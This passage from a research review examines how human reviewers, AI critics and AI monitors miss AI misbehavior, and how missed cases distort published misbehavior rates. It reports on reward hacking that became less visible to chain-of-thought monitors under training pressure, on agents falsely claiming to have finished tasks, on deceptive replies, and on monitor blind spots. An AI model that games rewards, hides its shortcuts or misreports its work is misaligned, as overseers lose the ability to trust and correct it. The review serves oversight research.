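| Unclear how fully a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
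| Other reasons | 19% |

A reviewer who approves a bad proposal because they misread it, or because they didn't know another team had already tried the idea, has missed something. Cases where two researchers expect different results are harder to classify. One of them may well be wrong, but nobody can tell which until someone does the research. If they disagree only about how much novelty should count, there is no fact that either could have missed.

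The same difficulty arose in the browser studies, where the tasks were more ordinary. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. Some participants changed their requests after seeing partial results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". That counts as a miss if the reference label reflects the original request, but not if it reflects what the user was willing to accept.

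An auditor could restrict the reference labels to cases on which experts agree, as Baig and colleagues did. The measured miss rate would then describe only the clearer cases, and reviewers probably do worse on the others. Experts who agree can also be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on many AI safety research tasks, so errors could go undetected even when nobody is trying to hide them.

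### Time, skill and missing evidence

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Part of this difference is a result of success rather than its cause, because repairing a defect takes time and someone who has found one has a reason to keep working. Participants also chose when to stop. Those who had only rerun the supplied example could have done so for another five minutes without learning anything new, so more time would have helped them only if they had used it to think of a different test.

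Thinking of the right test takes skill, and the evidence for this is somewhat better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and even advanced programmers fixed only 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so familiarity with the tools doesn't seem to substitute for knowing how to program.

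The proof judges' lower error rate can't be attributed to skill alone, because they also had more evidence to work with. A proof contains everything a reader needs to decide whether it is valid, and many of the judges also had an official solution. A programmer can get nearly as much evidence by running the code, but has to choose which inputs to test. The reviewer of a web agent's trace sees only what the agent looked at and may have to search for the rest. The evidence that would settle a dispute about a research proposal may not exist yet.

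Researchers would have to give the same faulty outputs to comparable groups of reviewers and change only the time allowed, the reviewers' expertise or the evidence available to separate these limits. None of these studies did that. The test of the redesigned browser display came closest to varying one thing, but the redesign changed how quickly people could reach the agent's own evidence, and they accepted as many wrong answers as before.

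## Reviewers working with AI help

An AI assistant could make up for some of the time, skill and evidence that reviewers lack. But the reviewer also has to judge the assistant's advice, and could abandon a correct verdict because the assistant gave a good explanation for a wrong one. Google DeepMind researchers warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

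### AI critics

Encouraging early results came from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in answers. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

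Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by deleting comments. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor re-rated the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6% of them. The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and the contractors had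 its critique in front of them when they decided. Still, the result suggests that a critic can find faults that a second review without one would miss.

These programs were short, and the planted bugs differed from the ones models make naturally. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reviewing an agent's changes to forty files.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each model will expose the other's false claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QuALITY, the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. The debaters could see the story but the judges couldn't, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text.

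Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. Selecting for more persuasive arguments made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with a debate, apparently because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

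Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

Later evidence is less favorable to debate. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped AI advisors less than it helped human advisors, and they suggest that this advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. Their advisors faced no opponent and no quotation check, so the study casts doubt on an assumption behind debate but doesn't test debate itself. In a direct test on fact-checking, a one-round debate made no difference.

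### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. People then checked sentences from Gemini's answers, with different groups seeing different parts of the fact-checker's work. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better.

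The only help that clearly raised people's accuracy was showing them the search results and quotations without the reasoning or verdict. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the fact-checker was right but lowered it to well below the unaided 61.5% where it was wrong.

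People could check the sentence against the quotations, but the check marks in the redesigned agent display only showed what the agent itself had reported.

In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice and were already more accurate without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it. An auditor's regular reviewers are probably more like this practiced group.

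### How an average can hide lost corrections

In July and August 2026, Shi and colleagues tested AI help on a wider range of safety tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's judgment.

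Some groups worked alone, and the others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence.
- **A divided task.** Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could edit those and answer the rest.

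Overall accuracy barely changed, but the results were very different for items the model got right and items it got wrong. The percentages in the first column are calculated from other figures the researchers report.

| | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, items sorted by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
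| Alone, items sorted by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's divided task | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet got about 653 right and 347 wrong. When people saw its candidate answers, they made about 48 more correct judgments among the 653 and about 56 fewer among the 347, a net loss of only about eight. But an auditor who already has Sonnet's verdicts gains little when a person agrees with the correct ones. The person adds most by correcting the wrong ones, and people did that much less often when they saw Sonnet's answers.

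These figures combine misses and false alarms, but the results for robot plans come closer to a miss rate. People working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for people with candidate answers and 15.1% for people with a divided task. People with help also rejected a smaller share of the safe plans. More misses and fewer false alarms would both lower the rate of misbehavior an audit measures.

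Seeing several candidate answers did little to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first on the deception task but also listed the right one, only 11% of the people who chose a listed answer chose the right one. In one example, a chatbot answered a question about the user's risk of an eating disorder as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive. Sonnet's panel included both an honest and a deceptive reading, and two of the three people who saw it decided the chatbot had been honest.

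Splitting the task into smaller questions often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

The comparison is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The table sorts items by the answer each model gave when tested separately, which wasn't always the advice people saw. Some reference labels may be wrong. In one case, people followed the model in calling an agent's behavior suspicious and were marked wrong, even though the transcript showed the agent leaking data.

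Even so, accuracy on the model's errors fell by 14 to 16 points with both kinds of help, and Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with different people and a different task. A chance difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

One response is to keep the person's judgment separate and use it only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. This approach worked less well on the broader set of tasks. A rule that always chose correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unaided group's would have been right 78.0% of the time, but the rules that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than using whichever source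 was better, because the models' confidence was too poor a guide to when they were wrong.

### Errors planted in the advice

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI assistant's advice to see whether experts would notice. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos without help, from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy. They then saw the assistant's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the assistant's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planting errors.

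The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. An expert caught an error by rating their agreement with the planted score at 1 or 2 out of 5, so a neutral rating counted as a miss. Larger errors were easier to catch, and the experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

Experts revised only 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Keeping the original score is usually sensible when the AI's advice is bad, but people who rarely revise their scores will rarely benefit from good advice. For example, the AI flagged a mistake that all 12 experts had accepted in a video on cell division, where the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase.

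The genuine advice seemed to help somewhat. On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But nobody rated the videos a second time without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. One researcher had also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' unaided scores, the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

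### Confirming a label already on the screen

Auditors also ask people to check the labels that software has assigned. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited detectors that label the behavior of AI agents. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. The detectors recorded whether the agent's final answer was right, whether it had recovered from a calculator error and whether it had rechecked a result.

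One of the researchers reviewed 90 traces with the detectors' labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all of a trace's labels in a single step. The detector for correct final answers appeared to agree with human review in 67 of 67 cases, but all of those agreements came from the one-step confirmations.

A reviewer's agreement with a detector doesn't validate the detector, because a reviewer who accepts labels without checking them will agree with a bad detector as readily as with a good one. Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer confirms three quarters of its labels without checking and judges the rest perfectly. The reviewer and the detector will agree on all of the unchecked cases and 70% of the checked ones, or 92.5% in total. The detector will look far more accurate than it is, and any miss the reviewer confirms will become part of the reference labels.

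A reviewer may read carefully before making a one-step confirmation, so some or all of the 67 may have been sound. Finding out requires labels from people who haven't seen the detector's, which Adeniji and colleagues also collected. Two annotators labeled 40 randomly chosen traces, and both agreed with the final-answer detector on all 40, which is real evidence that this detector works.

The result for recovery from errors was weaker. The reviewer who could see the labels agreed with the detector on all 19 comparable traces, while the two blind annotators agreed on 17 of 20 and 17 of 18. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, was 1.00 for the first reviewer but 0.32 and 0.64 for the annotators. Visible labels may explain only part of the difference, because the researchers had also revised this detector using traces from the first review.

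The first reviewer rejected the rechecking label in 14 of 81 cases, mostly because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check. The blind annotators agreed with each other about rechecking on only 30 of 40 traces, so even independent labels are not a very reliable reference for this behavior.

A high agreement figure could also make later reviewers less careful. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested a related effect on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate. The experiment didn't test whether people respond the same way.

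### When help is likely to work

AI help is most promising when the assistant's errors differ from those of the model under review. An assistant built on the same model may accept the same false claims and reassure the reviewer about the outputs that most need attention. Using another company's model may only partly solve this. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the models' errors and people's. An assistant that can run a test or find an outside source is more likely to catch the first model's errors.

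Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of 100 bad outputs. An assistant that flags 28 of the other 40 could raise the total to 88, if the reviewer accepts those warnings and still catches the original 60. An assistant that flags only four of the 40 could raise it to 64 at most. If the reviewer also trusted that assistant's approvals and let through five of the original 60, the total would be at most 59, which is fewer than the reviewer catches alone.

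Reviewers should also be more likely to stand by the problems they find themselves if they judge each output before seeing the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI. Shi and colleagues propose the same step but haven't tested it. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study worked in this order and seldom changed their scores afterward, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first.

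People who judge first can still be swayed by bad advice. Danry and colleagues' participants rated each headline before they saw the AI's verdict, and wrong verdicts still swayed them. Jones and colleagues saw people abandon correct answers they had been confident about. But an auditor who records the first judgments can use them to measure the reviewer's unaided sensitivity. The auditor can also send an output for another look if the reviewer flagged it either before or after seeing the advice, which would preserve the reviewer's original catches but add more false alarms to sort through.

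## Evidence from deployed systems

Outputs in ordinary use don't come with known correct answers to check them against, so researchers look for indirect signs of failure, such as user complaints. Developers publish misbehavior rates for their own products, but those rates depend on labels that outsiders can't easily check.

### Failures that users don't mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each conversation for failures and labeled them "visible" if the user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request, and "invisible" if the user gave no sign of a problem. It labeled conversations with both kinds "mixed".

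Claude found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failed conversations, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints would catch only 12% of failures. But users also react in mixed conversations, so the system could flag up to 21% of the failed conversations. It might still miss the problem that the user had overlooked.

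Short conversations also raise the 79% figure considerably. In nearly two thirds of the sample, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

That is still a large share, and it includes errors of the kind persuasive outputs produce. In one common pattern, called "the confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know enough to object.

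Potts and Sudhof had started by reading transcripts themselves. They found users asking very hard analytical questions, debugging complicated code, switching between languages and assuming a deep knowledge of pop culture. They write that reviewing a single transcript thoroughly can take extensive research, and that people can often do it only with AI help. Reviewers who get only a few minutes per conversation in an audit will therefore often give verdicts without really checking.

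The researchers used AI labels for this reason, but these labels also have weaknesses. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of the failure labels when they read the transcripts directly, and on 94% when they instead read a short report of features that three AI models had tagged in each conversation, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Two models reading the same report should agree more often, even if the report is wrong. Cohen's kappa was only 0.49 for whether a conversation contained a factual error. The researchers measured agreement between models but didn't compare the final labels with human ones, so the 63% is a rough estimate.

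Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still labeled invisible. That label means little here, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. The drop in the failure rate may also be somewhat overstated. Potts and Sudhof argue that Claude can reliably find faults in the old ChatGPT answers because it is much more capable than the models that wrote them. It has no such advantage when judging its own answers or GPT-5.4's.

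### Silence is not a verdict

The 79% figure is not a miss rate, because users, unlike reviewers, don't have to decide whether an output is acceptable. A user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up, and some will have noticed the mistake and fixed it themselves. The most common label in the WildChat study, "the walkaway", covers conversations that end with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. Many of those users probably knew the answer was bad.

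User complaints are a poor way to find cases for an audit, because users have no reason to flag a wrong answer that convinced them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card (April 2026) reports a test built from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. On this test, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes the test as a collection of especially error-prone cases, not a representative sample. The test also leaves out wrong answers that convinced users of the earlier models, since it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

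### Agents that report success after failing

When an agent is supposed to change something, such as a booking, database records can show whether it did. Advani (2026) used such records in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* to study "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. The data come from benchmarks with simulated customers and apps, so the rates of false success don't describe live traffic.

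The first benchmark, tau2-bench, covers customer service. Agents from eight model families made 9,876 attempts and failed 1,730 times. Advani classified 616 of the failures as false successes, or 36% of failures and about 6% of all attempts. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

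| Tasks | Failures | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one such set of tasks, and it may have differed in other ways.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, tests coding agents on everyday apps such as email and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, and they recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failures that Advani counted. That figure leaves out 1,042 attempts, across the two agent designs in the analysis, in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Counting them all as failures would lower the rate to about 49%. The models were also fairly old, and the newest was GPT-4o.

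People did little of the labeling. For tau2-bench, the database determined whether the agent had failed. A program then labeled each failure a false success or an honest failure by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". Annotators checked 200 failed attempts, half with each label. They read the whole exchange and gave their own label before seeing the program's. The two labels matched in 91.5% of cases.

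This supports the program's classification of the closing messages, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would notice a false claim of success. The annotators classified what the agent had claimed in attempts already known to have failed. A reviewer in an audit would have to discover the failure first, perhaps without access to the database.

Advani gave that harder task to AI judges, using pairs of one false success and one real success from tau2-bench. The best judge ranked them correctly only 64% of the time, and supplying the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

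A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges. If reviewers could read only the 10% of attempts ranked most suspicious, the classifier's ranking would show them 72% of the false successes, and the best judge's only 13%. About half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed new examples to work well on a different kind of task. But if an audit used one of these judges to choose what people read, reviewers would never see most of the false successes.

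### Looking for a visible difference

Reviewers who can't check an answer may try to judge it by how it reads. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether this could work for the small language model (about 3 billion parameters) that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. Apps often show the model's answers without further checks.

The researchers collected 3,019 of the model's short answers to test questions, each with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these answers, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. The researchers measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained a classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the right one higher about 55% of the time. A more flexible classifier did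 so 57% of the time.

Pandey and colleagues call the 55% result equivalent to chance, meaning that it fell below the 60% they had set as the minimum for a useful filter. The confidence interval runs from 52.5% to 57.1%, so there was a faint signal, but probably too faint to be useful. They also say that the model's errors were harder to detect than those of the three similar models they tested, but their own figure for one of these, Google's Gemma, is slightly lower, at 54%.

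No human readers took part. None of the 15 features captured an answer's content, which someone who knew the subject could use to reject a false answer. The result therefore applies to readers who can judge only by style. They may well respond to confidence or length, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, but with this model those cues would barely help them find the errors.

Asking the model the same question several times gave better evidence. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question and withheld the answer if the samples disagreed too much, 83% of the remaining factual answers were accurate, up from 43%, but the system answered only 28% of the questions. An auditor who sees one answer per question doesn't have this evidence, but could often get it easily.

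### When the warning sign fades

An auditor can also look for admissions of misconduct in a model's chain of thought. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning during training.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in its reasoning, fell by 61%. An auditor who tracked only those terms would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

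Reward-hacking terminology became less common, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If reward hacks also became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the terminology fell by a larger proportion than open discussion of reward hacks did.

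In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change.

The model's own writing was the misleading indicator here, and no human reviewer had approved the hacks. But reviewers often rely on such writing as evidence, as do the automated monitors used to produce some published rates.

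### The labels behind published rates

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reported how often two models deceived users in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An AI monitor read the models' chains of thought and flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking.

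OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. The monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive conversations (its recall, or sensitivity). Of the conversations it flagged, 81% were deceptive (its precision). The card's description of this test omits who labeled the conversations, whether the labelers could read the chain of thought, and how often they made mistakes.

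It also doesn't say what share of the test conversations were deceptive, which makes the precision hard to interpret. If half were, the two percentages would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. In ordinary use, it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies, so it can't have wrongly flagged honest ones at that rate. The test conversations must in that case have been unlike ordinary ones, and the 84% might not apply to ordinary use either.

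For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card (March 2026), OpenAI ran the same kind of deception test as in earlier cards and added two more behaviors, one of them calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues check such forecasts by applying the same measurement procedure to real traffic after a model's release. This is a good test of whether the forecast predicts what the graders will flag. But if the graders overlook some kind of deception, they will overlook it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

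In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI writes that its misalignment estimates from representative prompts likely contain "meaningful bias", because GPT-5.4 Thinking's misalignment rates in real conversations differed from those in replies regenerated from the same kind of prompts. OpenAI also suspects that its process for removing personal details causes some replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts.

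According to the same card, OpenAI uses an AI monitor for coding agents inside the company. The monitor grades each case from 0 to 4 for severity, and people mainly review those graded 3 or 4. The misbehavior reviewers can catch therefore depends on the monitor's grades, which OpenAI tested in several ways. Its staff labeled 21 real transcripts as severity 3 and another 63 as borderline. OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior.

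| Test cases | Graded 3 or higher | Graded 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 21 transcripts labeled severity 3 | 97.6% | At least 97.6% |
| 63 borderline transcripts | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity 3 cases, with their category removed from the instructions | Less than half | 95% |

The first row is reassuring about familiar problems, though 21 transcripts is a small set, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it found them. If earlier monitoring found them, the test would favor cases that monitors can detect. The last row matters more for misbehavior that nobody has thought to list. More than half of those cases would be graded below the level that people usually review. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that would send unusual cases with lower grades for closer review.

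All of these figures describe the monitor. Neither the GPT-5 card's account of deception monitoring nor the GPT-5.5 card's account of its coding-agent monitor reports what share of misbehavior the people who labeled the test cases caught. No such figure was found from any other developer, though the cards for newer models may include one.

The omission matters because a monitor's measured recall includes only the bad cases that the labelers recognized. Suppose a test set contains 100 deceptive conversations and the labelers recognize 70. The monitor flags 59 of those 70, along with 10 of the 30 that the labelers mistook for honest. Its true recall is 69%, but its measured recall is 84%, and the other ten catches count as false alarms.

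## How missed cases lower a measured misbehavior rate as models improve

An audit can miss a large share of misbehavior and still compare two models correctly. If it catches 60% of the bad outputs from both and raises no false alarms, it reports 60% of each true rate, and the rates stay in proportion. The comparison goes wrong when sensitivity differs between the models. With no false alarms, the measured rate is *s·p*, so for an old model (1) and a new one (2)

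*m*₂ / *m*₁ = (*s*₂ / *s*₁) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁)

An auditor usually knows only the measured rate. If it falls by a quarter, the new model may misbehave a quarter less often, or it may misbehave just as often while reviewers catch a quarter less of it. The four calculations below illustrate how missed cases can lower the measured rate. They use round or borrowed numbers and don't estimate the error in any real audit.

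### The same behavior, measured twice

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs misbehave both before and after a round of training, and reviewers never flag an acceptable output. For the sensitivities, take the programming result of Wen and colleagues, whose reviewers missed 29.6% of wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it. Sensitivity then falls from 70.4% to 52.1%, and the measured rates are

before: 0.704 × 10% = 7.0%

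after: 0.521 × 10% = 5.2%

The model produces 1,000 bad outputs in 10,000 both times, but reviewers catch 704 the first time and 521 the second. It therefore appears to misbehave 26% less often, although its behavior hasn't changed.

A real increase in misbehavior could also go unnoticed. The measured rate would stay at 7.0% after training if the true rate rose to 13.5% (7.04% / 0.521). The model could therefore misbehave 35% more often without raising the measured rate.

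The two sensitivities come from ten students judging wrong programs, so they may not apply to misbehavior or to other reviewers. The dispute over that study's training setup, though, affects the programming task less than it affects the study's other parts.

The same arithmetic shows how far sensitivity would have to fall to explain a published decline. OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, a fall of 56%. If we ignore false alarms, missed cases would explain the whole decline only if the monitor's sensitivity also fell by 56%, for example from 84% to 37%. If sensitivity fell as much as it did in the programming task, deception would still have declined by about 41%.

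### Removing the faults that are easy to see

Sensitivity, the share of faults that reviewers catch, can fall even if the model becomes no more persuasive. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 50 obvious faults, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Training then removes 80% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. If reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42%.

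| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 50 (reviewers catch 45) | 10 (reviewers catch 9) |
| Subtle faults | 50 (reviewers catch 15) | 40 (reviewers catch 12) |
| All faults | 100 (reviewers catch 60) | 50 (reviewers catch 21) |
| Overall sensitivity | 60% | 42% |

True faults fall by 50%, but measured faults fall by 65%. Reviewers still catch 90% of obvious faults and 30% of the rest, but obvious faults now make up a fifth of the total instead of half, so reviewers catch a smaller share overall. The model has improved in this case, but the audit overstates the improvement.

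Training is likely to remove faults unevenly if it relies on the same kind of judgment as the audit, because reviewers can only penalize the faults they notice and developers can only fix the ones they know about. Something similar happened when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly became less common, while those it didn't mention increased.

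There is also some evidence that more capable models make fewer obvious errors. Zhou and colleagues had an AI judge look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, in solutions from models of varying ability, and it found them in a smaller share of the stronger models' responses. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well AI models check difficult math, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two. Both studies used AI checkers, so they show that stronger models' remaining errors are harder for software to find, but only suggest that the same is true for people.

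Sensitivity could fall further as misbehavior becomes rarer, because people tend to miss a larger share of cases when there are fewer to find. The illustration leaves this out by keeping the 90% and 30% fixed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Adding more people didn't help at that level of rarity, because a majority vote is wrong more often than the typical voter when that voter is wrong more than half the time.

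An auditor can reduce this effect by using a classifier to choose what reviewers read, which raises the share of bad outputs they see. But an improved model would still produce fewer of the visible failures that may have made Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers more alert.

### Blind spots that a classifier and its reviewers share

When a classifier selects outputs for human review, an auditor can estimate how many bad ones it misses by having people label some of the outputs it didn't flag, as Stamatis and colleagues did. Suppose the classifier flags 70 of 100 bad outputs, and reviewers confirm 50 of those 70. Reviewers also read the unflagged outputs, which contain the other 30 bad ones, and find 5 of them.

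The reviewers now know of 55 bad outputs, 50 of which the classifier flagged. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 50 / 55, or 91%, when it is really 70%. The auditor will conclude that the classifier misses very little, although the audit has found only 55 of the 100 bad outputs.

The classifier's apparent sensitivity is too high because the reviewers tend to miss the same outputs as it does. They caught 71% of the bad outputs that it flagged but only 17% of those that it didn't. If they had caught 55% of each group, they would still have found 55 bad outputs, but only 38.5 of them would have been flagged. The apparent sensitivity would then have been 70%, which is the true value.

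Researchers who evaluate medical tests have studied the general form of this problem. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) proves that if a useful test and an imperfect reference make their errors independently, the test's measured sensitivity can be too low but never too high. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) cites Valenstein's 1990 finding that highly correlated errors make sensitivity look too high.

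Shared blind spots can also hide a change between models. Suppose the next model also produces 100 bad outputs, but more of them are of a kind that both the classifier and the reviewers tend to miss. The classifier flags 50, and reviewers confirm 30 of those and find 3 among the 50 unflagged. The classifier's apparent sensitivity is still 91% (30 / 33), although its true sensitivity has fallen to 50%. Because confirmed cases fell from 55 to 33 and the classifier seems to work as well as before, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the model misbehaves 40% less often.

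People and AI models share many errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet and groups of unassisted people were both wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors were independent. Some tasks were harder for everyone, but the hardest cases in an audit would produce the same overlap.

Omissions may be one kind of error that both people and AI models tend to miss. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both had more trouble noticing a missing step in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or an invented fact. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions.

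The evidence about people is mixed, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on objective errors. Omissions may therefore be no harder for people to catch than other errors in some kinds of work.

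A classifier may also share blind spots with the model it checks. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six AI models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 61% and 85% of its own.

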